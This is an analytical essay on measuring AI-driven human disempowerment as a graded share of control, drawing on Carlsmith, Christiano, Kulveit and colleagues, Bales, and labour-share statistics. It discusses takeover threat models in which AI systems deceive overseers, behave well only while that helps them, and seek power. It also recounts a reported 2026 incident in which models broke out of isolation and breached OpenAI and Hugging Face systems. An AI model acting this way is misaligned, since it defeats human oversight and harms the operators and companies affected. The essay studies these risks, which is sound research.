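# The human share of control: measuring disempowerment by AI as a matter of degree

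## What the share of control is and how it differs from a takeover

The share of control is the fraction of a society's resources, decisions or influence that humans direct, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can describe humans losing power to artificial intelligence (AI) by degrees. A takeover, the more familiar idea, is an event in which AI systems seize power from humans against their will. A takeover would lower the human share, but the share could also fall for decades without one, through ordinary purchases and delegation.

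### The event

The usual picture of an AI takeover owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. In this picture, an AI system gains such a lead, perhaps after deceiving its makers, and uses it to take control.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for this risk into six premises and gives each a probability. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that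 would but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Sixth, that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still presents a version of this argument as a leading one.

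Carlsmith's argument does not need a single dominant machine. Many misaligned systems of similar ability could compete and bargain with one another while humans had no part in the outcome, much as chimpanzees have little say in a world that no one human rules. So the number of AI systems does not distinguish a takeover from a gradual loss of control. His argument is about an event because its fifth premise is either true or false by 2070. That premise includes a quantity ("roughly all of humanity"), but only the far end of the scale matters to the argument.

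### Losing control without one

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on the Alignment Forum, was an early attempt to describe the rest of the scale. It starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people actually have. For example, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to find out what is true, and easier to measure wealth on paper than effective control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it works by trial and error against a measurable target. In the essay's scenario, investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect. Human control over the levers of power becomes less and less effective, and there may never be a moment when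 people agree that things have gone wrong.

The second half of the essay is closer to the older picture. In it, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, behave well while that helps them, and stop behaving well once humans could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at the same time. Even this could happen quietly. For example, military leaders could issue an order one day and find that nothing happens.

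In the comments, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, disputed how far apart the two halves are, arguing that the intermediate states are unstable. He said that people who still had fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano largely agreed about the eventual outcome and expected a robot takeover to follow the slow part fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the slow part because he thought it contained the last chances to act.

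If Shulman is right, the human share would pass quickly through the middle of the scale, and measuring it would be useful mainly as a warning. But he also allowed for a lasting mix, in which AI systems take over the United States and China, say, while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control. We could say how much of that world humans still direct, even though there is no good answer to whether AI has "taken over" it.

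The main statement of the graded view is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI systems intent-aligned, meaning that the systems try to do what the person or organisation they act for wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation even if each AI system faithfully does the job somebody gave it.

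The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A shop stocks coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mostly because someone needs their work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials cannot treat all of them too badly, and even a dictator's police are people who might refuse an order. Harmful ideologies have also had limits, because they could not outlast the communities that carried them.

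AI could end companies' and states' dependence on people. If machines do the work and the thinking more cheaply, companies and states that don't use them fall behind their competitors. Wages stop being people's main source of income, the state can draw its revenue from AI profits, and voting and consumer choice lose force because institutions no longer depend on the people who vote and buy. People also can't count on one institution to repair another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that helps with the economic problem, but it also gives the state leverage over citizens, who used to fund it and now live on its payments. At the end of this process humans are disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

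The weak point in this argument is the evidence for a link between institutions needing people and serving them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the link is hard to see because nobody has observed a society without it. Their nearest historical case is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes, so its rulers can be less responsive to its people. This case is suggestive, but oil states still need human soldiers, clerks and engineers, so it covers only part of the change that the argument predicts. It also leaves open how fast institutions would drift once they no longer needed people.

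### Domination, incapacitation, disenfranchisement

"Disempowered" can mean several things, and a share of control measures only one of them well. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, separates the meanings by the kind of power involved.

Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. It can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. Power-to is the capacity to achieve things. Bales is most concerned with people's capacity to build a good life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. He calls the loss of that capacity incapacitation. His remaining term, disenfranchisement, applies to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals,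 "to the extent that humans lack influence over civilisation's shape."

That definition of disenfranchisement implies a fraction, because it compares human influence over where civilisation goes with all the influence there is over it. Domination and incapacitation arguably come in degrees too, since Bales defines power-over and power-to by extent. But they are facts about particular people, and there is no obvious total of which each person holds a part.

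Humans can have a very small share of control without being dominated or incapacitated. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans then have almost no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales grants that some people would refuse to call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open.

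He also uses the distinction between power-to and power-over to rebut the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. That argument assumes that any power one party gains is lost by another. This is true of power-over, because dominating means dominating someone, but not of power-to. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, but the claim that humans will therefore lose power relies on power-over.

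Shares of power-to are zero-sum because the human and non-human shares add up to 1, even though power-to itself need not be zero-sum. If AI systems create a great deal of new capacity and direct it themselves, the human share falls even though no human can do less than before.

Bales, writing about takeover, thinks large-scale disenfranchisement is most plausible if some AI systems have goals that span long periods and large distances. Systems with small, short-term goals would have little reason to steer civilisation. He concedes in a footnote that many such systems might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but he sets that possibility aside. Kulveit and colleagues take up a very similar case.

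### Writing it as a number

A paper on military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), calls for research towards a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within that one domain. A weighted average is about the simplest candidate:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *i* runs over the resources or decisions in the society. The weight *w_i* is how much each one matters, and *h_i*, from 0 to 1, is how far humans direct it. A resource is human-directed if it is used as some human wants and that human could redirect it after changing their mind. *S* ranges from 0, when humans direct nothing, to 1, when they direct everything.

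In an invented country with only three activities, household spending has weight 50 and *h* = 0.9, corporate investment has weight 30 and *h* = 0.5, and public administration has weight 20 and *h* = 0.4. Then *S* = (45 + 15 + 8) / 100 = 0.68. *S* would also be 0.68 in a country where humans fully control 68 of the 100 units and have no control over the other 32, but life there would be very different, especially if the 32 included the army.

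*S* can fall because some *h_i* falls, as when a ministry starts approving whatever its software recommends. It can also fall because the total grows. If humans direct 90 units out of 100 and AI systems then build and direct another 900, *S* drops from 0.9 to 0.09 even though humans still direct 90. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version of this second case relative disempowerment.

*h* measures human control over a resource, not over the machine that handles it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A water supply run by software that no official understands could still have a high *h*, as long as people get the water they want and can change what the system does when they want something else.

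*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar quantity, effective human agency, which varies over time between 0 (no meaningful agency) and 1 (strong human influence). The paper notes that higher values mean more agency but that the scale is not calibrated. It also distinguishes this quantity from the probability that humanity avoids permanently losing its agency once some hazardous process is under way. *S* likewise describes a state of affairs at one moment, so a low value does not by itself show that the loss is permanent.

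The formula settles very little on its own, but it separates four kinds of disagreement, and any objection to the measure involves one or more of them. People may dispute the weights. In Bales's galaxy case, *S* is close to 1 if the sum covers only Earth and close to 0 if it covers the Milky Way, even if everyone agrees about who controls what. They may dispute the attribution, meaning the value of *h*. Christiano's investors own their companies outright but may not direct them. They may accept a figure for resources but doubt that it measures influence well, because half the shares in a company can carry all the control or none. Or they may agree on every number and still argue about whether 0.4 is a bad value and whether a society at 0.4 could return to a higher one.

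### What the graded picture gains and loses

On this scale, a takeover is one path, in which *S* falls from near 1 to near 0 in a short time and against people's will. If people willingly hand over the same things across fifty years, *S* can end at the same value. A graded description covers both paths and any that stop partway, without requiring a claim about what any AI system is trying to do. It also lets researchers look for change early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small losses of control may escape notice until humans have already ceded authority, and suggests that repeated measurement over time, as in a longitudinal study, might detect them sooner. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics with the same hope.

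The drawback of measuring a share of control is that there is no longer a clear event to forecast. Carlsmith could attach a probability to each premise and combine them, and a reader who disagreed could say which probability was too high. Forecasters could also estimate the chance that *S* will be below 0.5 in 2070, but two who expected exactly the same future might give different answers because they weighted its parts differently. When 2070 came, they might not agree on who had been right.

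It is also harder to picture how a slow decline would be prevented. In Carlsmith's account, people get chances to correct course, as when a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A slow decline offers few such chances. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each transfer of a decision to a machine may be reasonable, while together the transfers weaken the institutions people could have used to reverse them. Whoever calls for a stop first also loses out. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because every limit means giving up some value, which creates a reason to get round it.

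*S* also doesn't show which humans are in charge. It counts all humans together, and *h* is high whenever some human directs the resource, so a single dictator who commanded every company, army and data centre would give *S* = 1. Bales likewise counts rule by the whims of one person as human influence over civilisation, and he treats a group that uses AI to seize power from everyone else as a separate danger. Such a seizure can even raise *S*. If a small clique took an economy back from AI systems that had been running it for their own ends, *S* would jump, but almost everybody would have as little say as before. Measuring the concentration of human power therefore requires a second number, for how the human share is divided among people.

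## When resources run by AI agents count as human-controlled

Computing the share of control *S* requires a value of *h*, the degree of human direction, for each resource. This value is easy to assign when a person does the work, as when someone drives her own van and chooses the destination and the route. It is harder to assign when an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, drives the van for her. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe the usual division of labour, in which people set the end goal and the agent chooses the sub-goals and the plan. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the car decides when to brake. Nobody could use the taxi if they had to specify every action, but Chai and Railton add that leaving these choices to the agent reduces human control and oversight.

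Four facts about such an arrangement might determine *h*: who owns the resource, whether the agent is trying to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, whether the principal could redirect or stop it, and whether the principal understands enough for that choice to be their own. Each gives the wrong answer in some cases. Most of those cases are older than AI, because people have long let others manage their property and make decisions for them.

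### Legal ownership

Ownership is the easiest of these to check, because registers and accounts record it, but it is a poor guide to control when the owner has no say. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, gives the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian runs it. The child has the interest in the business and the guardian has the power over it, though one person usually has both. If an AI agent replaces the guardian and nobody can dismiss it until the child comes of age, the register still shows a human owner, but no human directs the business.

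Means's article set out the evidence for *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which he published a year later with the lawyer Adolf Berle and which became a foundational text on the separation of ownership and control. He considered a company to be controlled by whoever could actually choose its board, and he tried to identify who that was at the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. By his count, managers with almost no stake of their own controlled 44% of the companies and 58% of their combined wealth. Groups owning at least half of the stock controlled 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth. The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder held 0.34% of its stock. A shareholder that small could either abstain or sign the vote over to a committee the managers had picked, so the managers could more or less appoint their own successors.

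Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses, and other scholars have since disputed his account of the separation of ownership and control. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, find that ownership patterns in American companies historically varied a good deal, but they still consider the separation a suitable reference point.

The managers Berle and Means described were people, though, so separating ownership from control did not lower the human share of control. If AI agents took over the managers' role while shareholders stayed as passive as in 1929, the human share would fall without any change in the share register.

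### What the agent is trying to do

Another possibility is to look at the agent's aims. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this intent alignment, for instance on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it is trying to get what H wants but is wrong about what that is.

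An aligned agent can use a resource in a way its principal doesn't want. If it buys the wrong fruit, H complains and the agent buys oranges the next day. But suppose an agent misjudges how much risk the members of a pension fund will accept and locks their savings into a twenty-year investment. The members don't direct that money, even though the agent meant well.

The test can also reject an arrangement that people do control. Christiano separates alignment from the wider "control problem", which includes methods such as putting an AI system in a secure box. A system might have strange goals of its own but be boxed in so tightly that it can only answer questions from chemists, who check every answer. That system isn't aligned with anyone, but the chemists still decide what to use its computers for.

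Intent is also hard to observe. Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what counts as an AI system's motive and even less clear what "what H wants" means. A system's training objective is a poor guide to its motive. He notes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to call that their motive. An agent's good intent is a reason to expect *h* to stay high, but anyone assigning *h* today needs something they can check.

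### Redirecting and stopping

It is easier to check whether a principal could make the agent do something else, because someone can give a new instruction and see what happens. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that in an organisation of people, the boss always keeps this power. She can overturn any subordinate's decision, so she can delegate only informally, by letting decisions stand even when she is tempted to reverse them. Her power over an employee depends on law and on other people, who will cancel the employee's pass if she asks. With an AI agent, she also needs technical means, such as passwords that the agent can't change.

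People can have the power to redirect resources even if they haven't used it for years. Means describes how Rockefeller, with 14.5% of one company's stock, won a contest over its board in 1929 with 59% of the votes and ousted Colonel Stewart, who had been running it. Until the vote, it would have been hard to say which of the two controlled the company. Engineers can test whether they have this power over an AI agent by ordering it to change course. Such a test proves less than a real contest, however, because a system might obey while obeying serves it and stop later, as some do in the scenario of *What failure looks like*.

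The test gives the wrong result when people can stop an agent but can't redirect it. For example, an agent might run a town's waterworks. The council can switch the agent off at any time, but the last human operators retired years ago, so doing that would cut off the town's water. If the council wants cheaper water and can't get the agent to provide it, it can only keep the current service or go without. Counting the waterworks as fully human-directed because the council can switch the agent off would be a mistake.

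It can err the other way if we apply it to too short a stretch of time. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots normally defer to an automatic avoidance system, since they have only a moment to react. Nobody deliberates over that manoeuvre, but *h* should still reflect human direction of the policy, because people chose the rule beforehand and can change it afterwards.

### Understanding enough to choose

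A principal may have every right and every technical means to overrule an agent and still never have grounds to do so. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their model shows how the two come apart. A principal and an agent have to pick one project out of several that look alike at first. The principal finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

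$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

where *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her and *g_P(E)* is the cost of informing herself. In the simplest version of the model, *α* is the probability that she and the agent prefer the same project.

Take an overloaded manager with *E* = 0.1 and a diligent agent with *e* = 0.9. She makes an informed choice in 10% of cases and approves the agent's proposal unseen in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If *α* is 0.95, she gets her favourite project in 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.95 = 87% of cases. If *α* is 0.3, she gets it in only 34%. Her unseen approvals look the same either way, so she could learn which kind of agent she has only from the few cases she investigates. For the same reason, researchers can measure a high rate of approval but can infer little from it alone about who is deciding.

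This is why understanding matters even when the agent is faithful. If the manager knew that *α* was 0.95, she could leave nearly everything to the agent and still get what she wanted. But she can only learn *α* by examining some of the decisions herself, and she would have to keep examining them to notice if it fell from 0.95 to 0.3.

One part of the theory fits AI agents badly. In the model, one drawback of a principal informing herself is that her employee works less hard, because he expects her to overrule him. An AI agent may not reduce its effort for that reason. The other causes of lost control that Aghion and Tirole list, such as overload and urgency, apply readily to AI agents. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who see nothing until the thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it. People supervising software that writes faster than they can read are in a similar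 position.

How much a principal has to understand is a central question in the debate over "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the politics of autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine could kill and nobody would be responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so it would have acted differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies fails a test of this kind. It labeled the photographs correctly because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. An agent that manages money can also produce the results its owner wants for reasons unrelated to the owner, and this may become apparent only when conditions change.

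The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be the operator or make any last-minute decision, but must meet both parts of the condition. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the condition fails because each group meets only one part.

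Almost everybody would fail the understanding test on a strict reading, because few patients know how an anaesthetic works and few clients could draft their own pleadings. A client only needs to know roughly what she stands to win or lose, what else she could do, and whether her lawyer tends to get results. Townspeople likewise don't need to understand the software that runs their waterworks.

### An owner that did not direct: July 2026

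In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Measured by legal ownership, humans controlled every machine involved, even though neither company wanted its machines to be used this way.

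The intent test is harder to apply. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. It had also said that they had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Both statements can be true if the models tried to solve the problem they were given and ignored what the company wanted from the exercise. By Christiano's definition that counts as misalignment, unless the models somehow believed OpenAI wanted them to break out, which can't be determined from the two statements.

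The record is clearer on redirection and understanding. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers OpenAI's technical report, which describes several signs before the breach that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. It was running the tests and could have halted them, so it had formal authority over the models, but it lacked real authority because it did not understand in time what they were doing. The machines involved had an *h* close to 0 during the break-in.

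Blame is a separate matter. A drunk driver has lost proper control of the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. People at OpenAI likewise chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and they can be responsible for the outcome without having directed it.

### One hundred units, several answers

Suppose an economy has 100 equal units of resources. People run 20 of them directly, and AI agents run the other 80. For 50 of those, the agents follow instructions, and their owners understand them well enough to redirect or stop them. For another 20, the owners approve the agents' proposals without understanding them. The last 10 belong to no human, and nobody can redirect the agents that run them.

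| Who runs the units | Units | Direct action | Legal ownership | Right to refuse | Informed redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agents that follow instructions and can be stopped | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agents whose owners approve without understanding | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Agents nobody can redirect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Human share** | **100** | **20%** | **90%** | **90%** | **70%** |

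The intent test has no column because the description doesn't specify what the agents are trying to do. If every agent were faithful to some person, the human share under this test would be 100%, because even the 10 units that nobody can redirect would count.

Of the three figures, 70% best fits the definition of a human-directed resource. 20% is too low because it implies that a woman who hires a driver has given up control of her van. 90% is too high because it gives full credit for signatures on papers that the signers couldn't judge.

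One could reasonably give the 20 rubber-stamped units partial credit. If *x* is their average *h*, the human share is 70% + 20% × *x*. Suppose their owners are all like the overloaded manager. If we credit the owners only with the choices they make themselves, *x* is 0.1 and the human share is 72%. If we credit them with every outcome they would have chosen, and their agents' preferences match theirs 95% of the time, *x* is 0.87 and the share is about 87%. I would give the second figure much less weight because it depends on a match that the owners can't confirm.

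The figures also move differently over time. Suppose the agents become so reliable that the owners of 30 of the 50 well-understood units stop reading the reports. No property changes hands, so the share by legal ownership stays at 90%, but the share by informed redirection falls from 70% to 40%. (Whether owners would keep even their 90% in the long run depends on other things, such as how much they save.)

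### Whether faithful agents extend human control

The case for counting agent-run resources as human-controlled is strongest when the agent is perfectly aligned. A client with a good lawyer gets results she could not get alone. She sets the aim, the lawyer finds the means, and she can change her mind or hire someone else. On AXRP, Christiano imagined aligned AI systems doing for people everything that people now do for one another. An aligned agent would also try to find out what its principal wants. In Christiano's 2018 essay, it weighs how important a decision is to the principal against how annoying a question would be. Someone with a hundred such agents directs far more than she could alone, and a measure that counted only direct action would record this gain in control as a loss.

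One objection is that the agent may shape the wants it serves. An agent that chooses what its principal reads, which options she sees and how they are described can change what she wants without disobeying her. It may do this without any bad motive, for example by offering her arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Its actions would then match her wants perfectly, so the intent test could not detect the change. Even the understanding test could miss it, since she might understand all the options and sincerely prefer the one the agent had led her to prefer. The managers in Means's companies had a cruder version of this advantage, because they picked the committee that voted on their shareholders' behalf.

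Friends, teachers and advertisers also shape what people want, and people can still direct things, so an AI agent's influence on a person's wants doesn't by itself rule out human control. The tracking condition suggests a way to draw the line. Under human control, the agent would act differently if the person's reasons were different. If the person's wants would instead have changed with the agent's recommendations, the agent is mostly influencing the person. Researchers could test for this by randomly varying the recommendations and measuring how far people's stated wants follow. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a person who changes her mind after learning a true and relevant fact has not lost control.

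Another objection is that agents can each serve their principals faithfully and together produce a result that none of the principals chose. Suppose ten people each own a boat on the same lake, and an agent runs each boat. An extra day's fishing earns a boat's owner 100 dollars but depletes the stock, which costs each of the ten owners 30 dollars in later catches. Each agent sends its boat out because the extra day leaves its own principal 70 dollars better off, whatever the others do. With all ten boats out, every owner ends up with 100 − 300 = −200 dollars. Each owner could recall her boat, but she would lose another 70 dollars if she did so alone.

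In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems already act as centres of power in their own right, and that law should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue this partly because these systems shape outcomes in ways that are neither fully predictable nor fully attributable to any single human. But markets and elections also produce such outcomes with only humans taking part. This reasoning supports a low *h* for some joint outcomes, but it doesn't show that principals have lost control of their individual agents.

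In the lake example, it helps to count the fish stock separately from the boats. Each boat has an *h* near 1, because its owner can send it wherever she likes. The stock has an *h* near 0 if no one can limit the total catch, and a high one if a human authority can set a quota that the agents obey. Fishers emptied lakes in this way long before AI, so a low value does not by itself show that humans have lost control to machines. AI agents would make the problem worse if they emptied the lake before the owners had time to meet, but ten faithful agents might also negotiate a quota more easily than their owners could.

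## Economic figures that could stand in for human control

Judging *h* separately for every van and waterworks in a country would take a great many investigators. It would be much less work to find a proxy, an observable figure that can stand in for the unobservable share of control. A good proxy would fall when humans direct less of the economy and otherwise stay the same.

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems they study:

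- For the economy, they list labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; and patterns in how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centric industries.
- For culture, they list the proportion of widely consumed content that humans, as opposed to AI, primarily create; the prevalence and depth of personal relationships between humans and AI; and changes in cultural transmission as AI spreads. They also want tests of how well frontier AI systems can influence people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, and closer monitoring of how deployed systems influence their users.
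- For politics, they list the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether humans can understand it; the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and security apparatuses; and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

They want similar metrics for narrower systems such as research and education. They would also track how systems affect each other by looking for early warnings of feedback loops, studying past technological transitions, and analyzing AI's part in activities like lobbying that turn one kind of power into another.

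In 2026 the labour share appears to be the only item on this list that a statistical agency publishes as a regular series. Most of the others need a definition first, because researchers could easily disagree about which industries are "AI-heavy" or when an AI system has "primarily" made a decision. The stated aim of the website *Tracking AI Influence* is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. It has space for three key indicators and a feed of recent news, so it could cover only a small part of the list. Its subject also differs slightly from human control, because AI can gain influence over work that people still direct.

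### Labour's share of income

BLS (2026), the statistics agency of the US labour department, defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. It put the share at 52.8% for American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported 53.0% for the third quarter and called it the lowest since the series began in 1947. That could be a record low only if the agency had since revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The agency's first estimate for the second quarter had been 52.9%, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026), so changes of a tenth of a point mean very little.

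The level depends on what statisticians include. In the third quarter, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing GDP (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure covers the whole economy and leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, which helps explain why it is lower. Kulveit and colleagues use another dataset, in which the share stayed at around 60% for over a century. The BLS series has been less steady, falling from 66.2% in late 1960 to mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

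Most of that fall happened before AI could do much office work. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to companies moving well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently. None of these causes necessarily reduces human control. If a company moves a factory from Ohio to Vietnam, the American labour share can fall even though people still own, manage and staff the factory.

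The labour share can also miss a loss of control. A warehouse where software assigns every task, and nobody can overrule it, still pays wages. The labour share better measures how much an economy needs people's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because they need them, a falling labour share could be an early warning that people's bargaining position is weakening, which could happen years before anyone lost the power to direct anything.

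### Household consumption

Consumption is a more direct sign of whether the economy produces what people want. It consists of household spending on goods and services, plus some spending on households' behalf, such as medical care that an insurer pays for. McGeever's February 2026 Reuters column, *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, puts consumer spending at around 70% of American GDP. Kulveit and colleagues give the same figure and take it as evidence that human wants drive most demand.

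An investment boom can lower household consumption's share of GDP without taking any choice away from households. Suppose GDP is 100 and households spend 70. If companies spend another 10 on data centres, all of it on domestic production, GDP rises to 110 and the consumption share falls from 70% to about 64%, although every household buys exactly what it bought before. Such spending is already large. McGeever reports that four big technology companies had committed about $650 billion to AI for 2026.

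Households can also keep the consumption share up for a while after their earnings weaken. McGeever notes that rising asset prices had helped sustain consumption while companies hired less, and that the savings rate had dropped to 3.5%, its lowest in more than three years. He adds that the wealthiest Americans may do most of the household spending. The consumption share could therefore stay near 70% while most people's earnings shrank. It would also stay there if households left their shopping to AI agents and stopped checking what the agents bought.

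### Ownership of capital

Wealth statistics divide assets among households, companies, governments and foreign owners. A statistician could in principle estimate what percentage of capital humans own by tracing company shares through funds and holding companies to people. Today the figure would be close to 100%, because the law generally doesn't let an AI system own property.

The figure therefore has little room to move until the law changes, and then it could move for the wrong reason. Suppose a new law lets AI systems hold title to land, and a farmer puts her fields in an AI system's name to save tax. She keeps the right to direct the system and to take the fields back. Human ownership has fallen by one farm, but *h* is the same. The opposite error is also possible. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that might effectively own themselves, and such a system could operate behind a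 human name on the register. (How the human portion of ownership would change over decades is a separate question, which depends on saving and returns.)

### Spending that no human approves

Kulveit and colleagues do not define "unsupervised AI spending". The most natural reading is the total value of payments that AI systems make without a human approving them. Payment records usually identify the account holder but don't show whether a person or software placed the order, so companies would have to report these payments separately.

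Any measure of unsupervised spending by AI agents depends on what counts as approval. Suppose a hotel manager lets an agent spend up to 4,000 dollars a month on linen. All of this spending is unsupervised if approval means looking at each order, but none of it is if setting the budget is enough. If she has been checking every order above 50 dollars and raises that limit to 500, unsupervised spending jumps under the first definition, although she can still cancel the arrangement at any time. If the hotel then requires her to click "approve" on every order and she clicks without reading, recorded unsupervised spending falls to zero, but she has no more control than before. An agent that repeatedly bought and returned the same towels would also inflate the total, just as repeated trades and visits can inflate trading volume and web traffic.

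### AI's share of GDP

National accountants divide the income from producing GDP mainly into employees' pay and owners' surplus. Most of the rest is taxes on production and the mixed income of self-employed people. Only people can be employees, and software and computers count as capital. So when an AI system does work that a clerk used to do, the accounts treat the income from it as a return to the system's owner, like income from a crane. They have no separate category for AI's share of income, however much work AI does.

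A hypothetical law office shows how the income gets mixed into the other categories. The office earns 300 after its other costs, pays 100 to its clerks and keeps 200 as profit. It then replaces the clerks with an AI service that costs 30. The AI company pays 10 of this to its engineers and keeps 20 as profit. Total income is still 300, but wages have fallen from 100 to 10 and profits have risen from 200 to 290. The totals would be the same if ordinary software had replaced the clerks.

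An economist could defend three estimates of AI's share. AI's contribution might be 100 (the former cost of the work), 30 (the price of the service) or 20 (the AI company's surplus), which are 33%, 10% and 7% of the same total. If a competitor then offers the service for 15, the share based on price halves, even though AI does as much work as before and the same people direct it.

Many economic models have the same gap. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, either labour or capital can perform an automated task, so AI has no category of its own. The production function in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) does give machines a separate term:

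$$Y = A\,F(K,\; L + M)$$

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is AI compute and robots. Adding *M* to *L* means machines can replace people perfectly. If markets pay the same for a unit of human work and a unit of machine work, people and machines split the income from work in proportion to how much each does. Suppose work earns 60% of GDP and machines do nine times as much work as people. AI's share of GDP is then 54%, labour's is 6% and ordinary capital's is the other 40%.

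A statistical agency could adopt this division, but it would have to count machines in units of human work, which is hard for tasks that no person has ever done. Even a perfect count would only measure who does the work, and people could still direct an economy in which AI did 54% of it.

### Why the labour share might tend to zero

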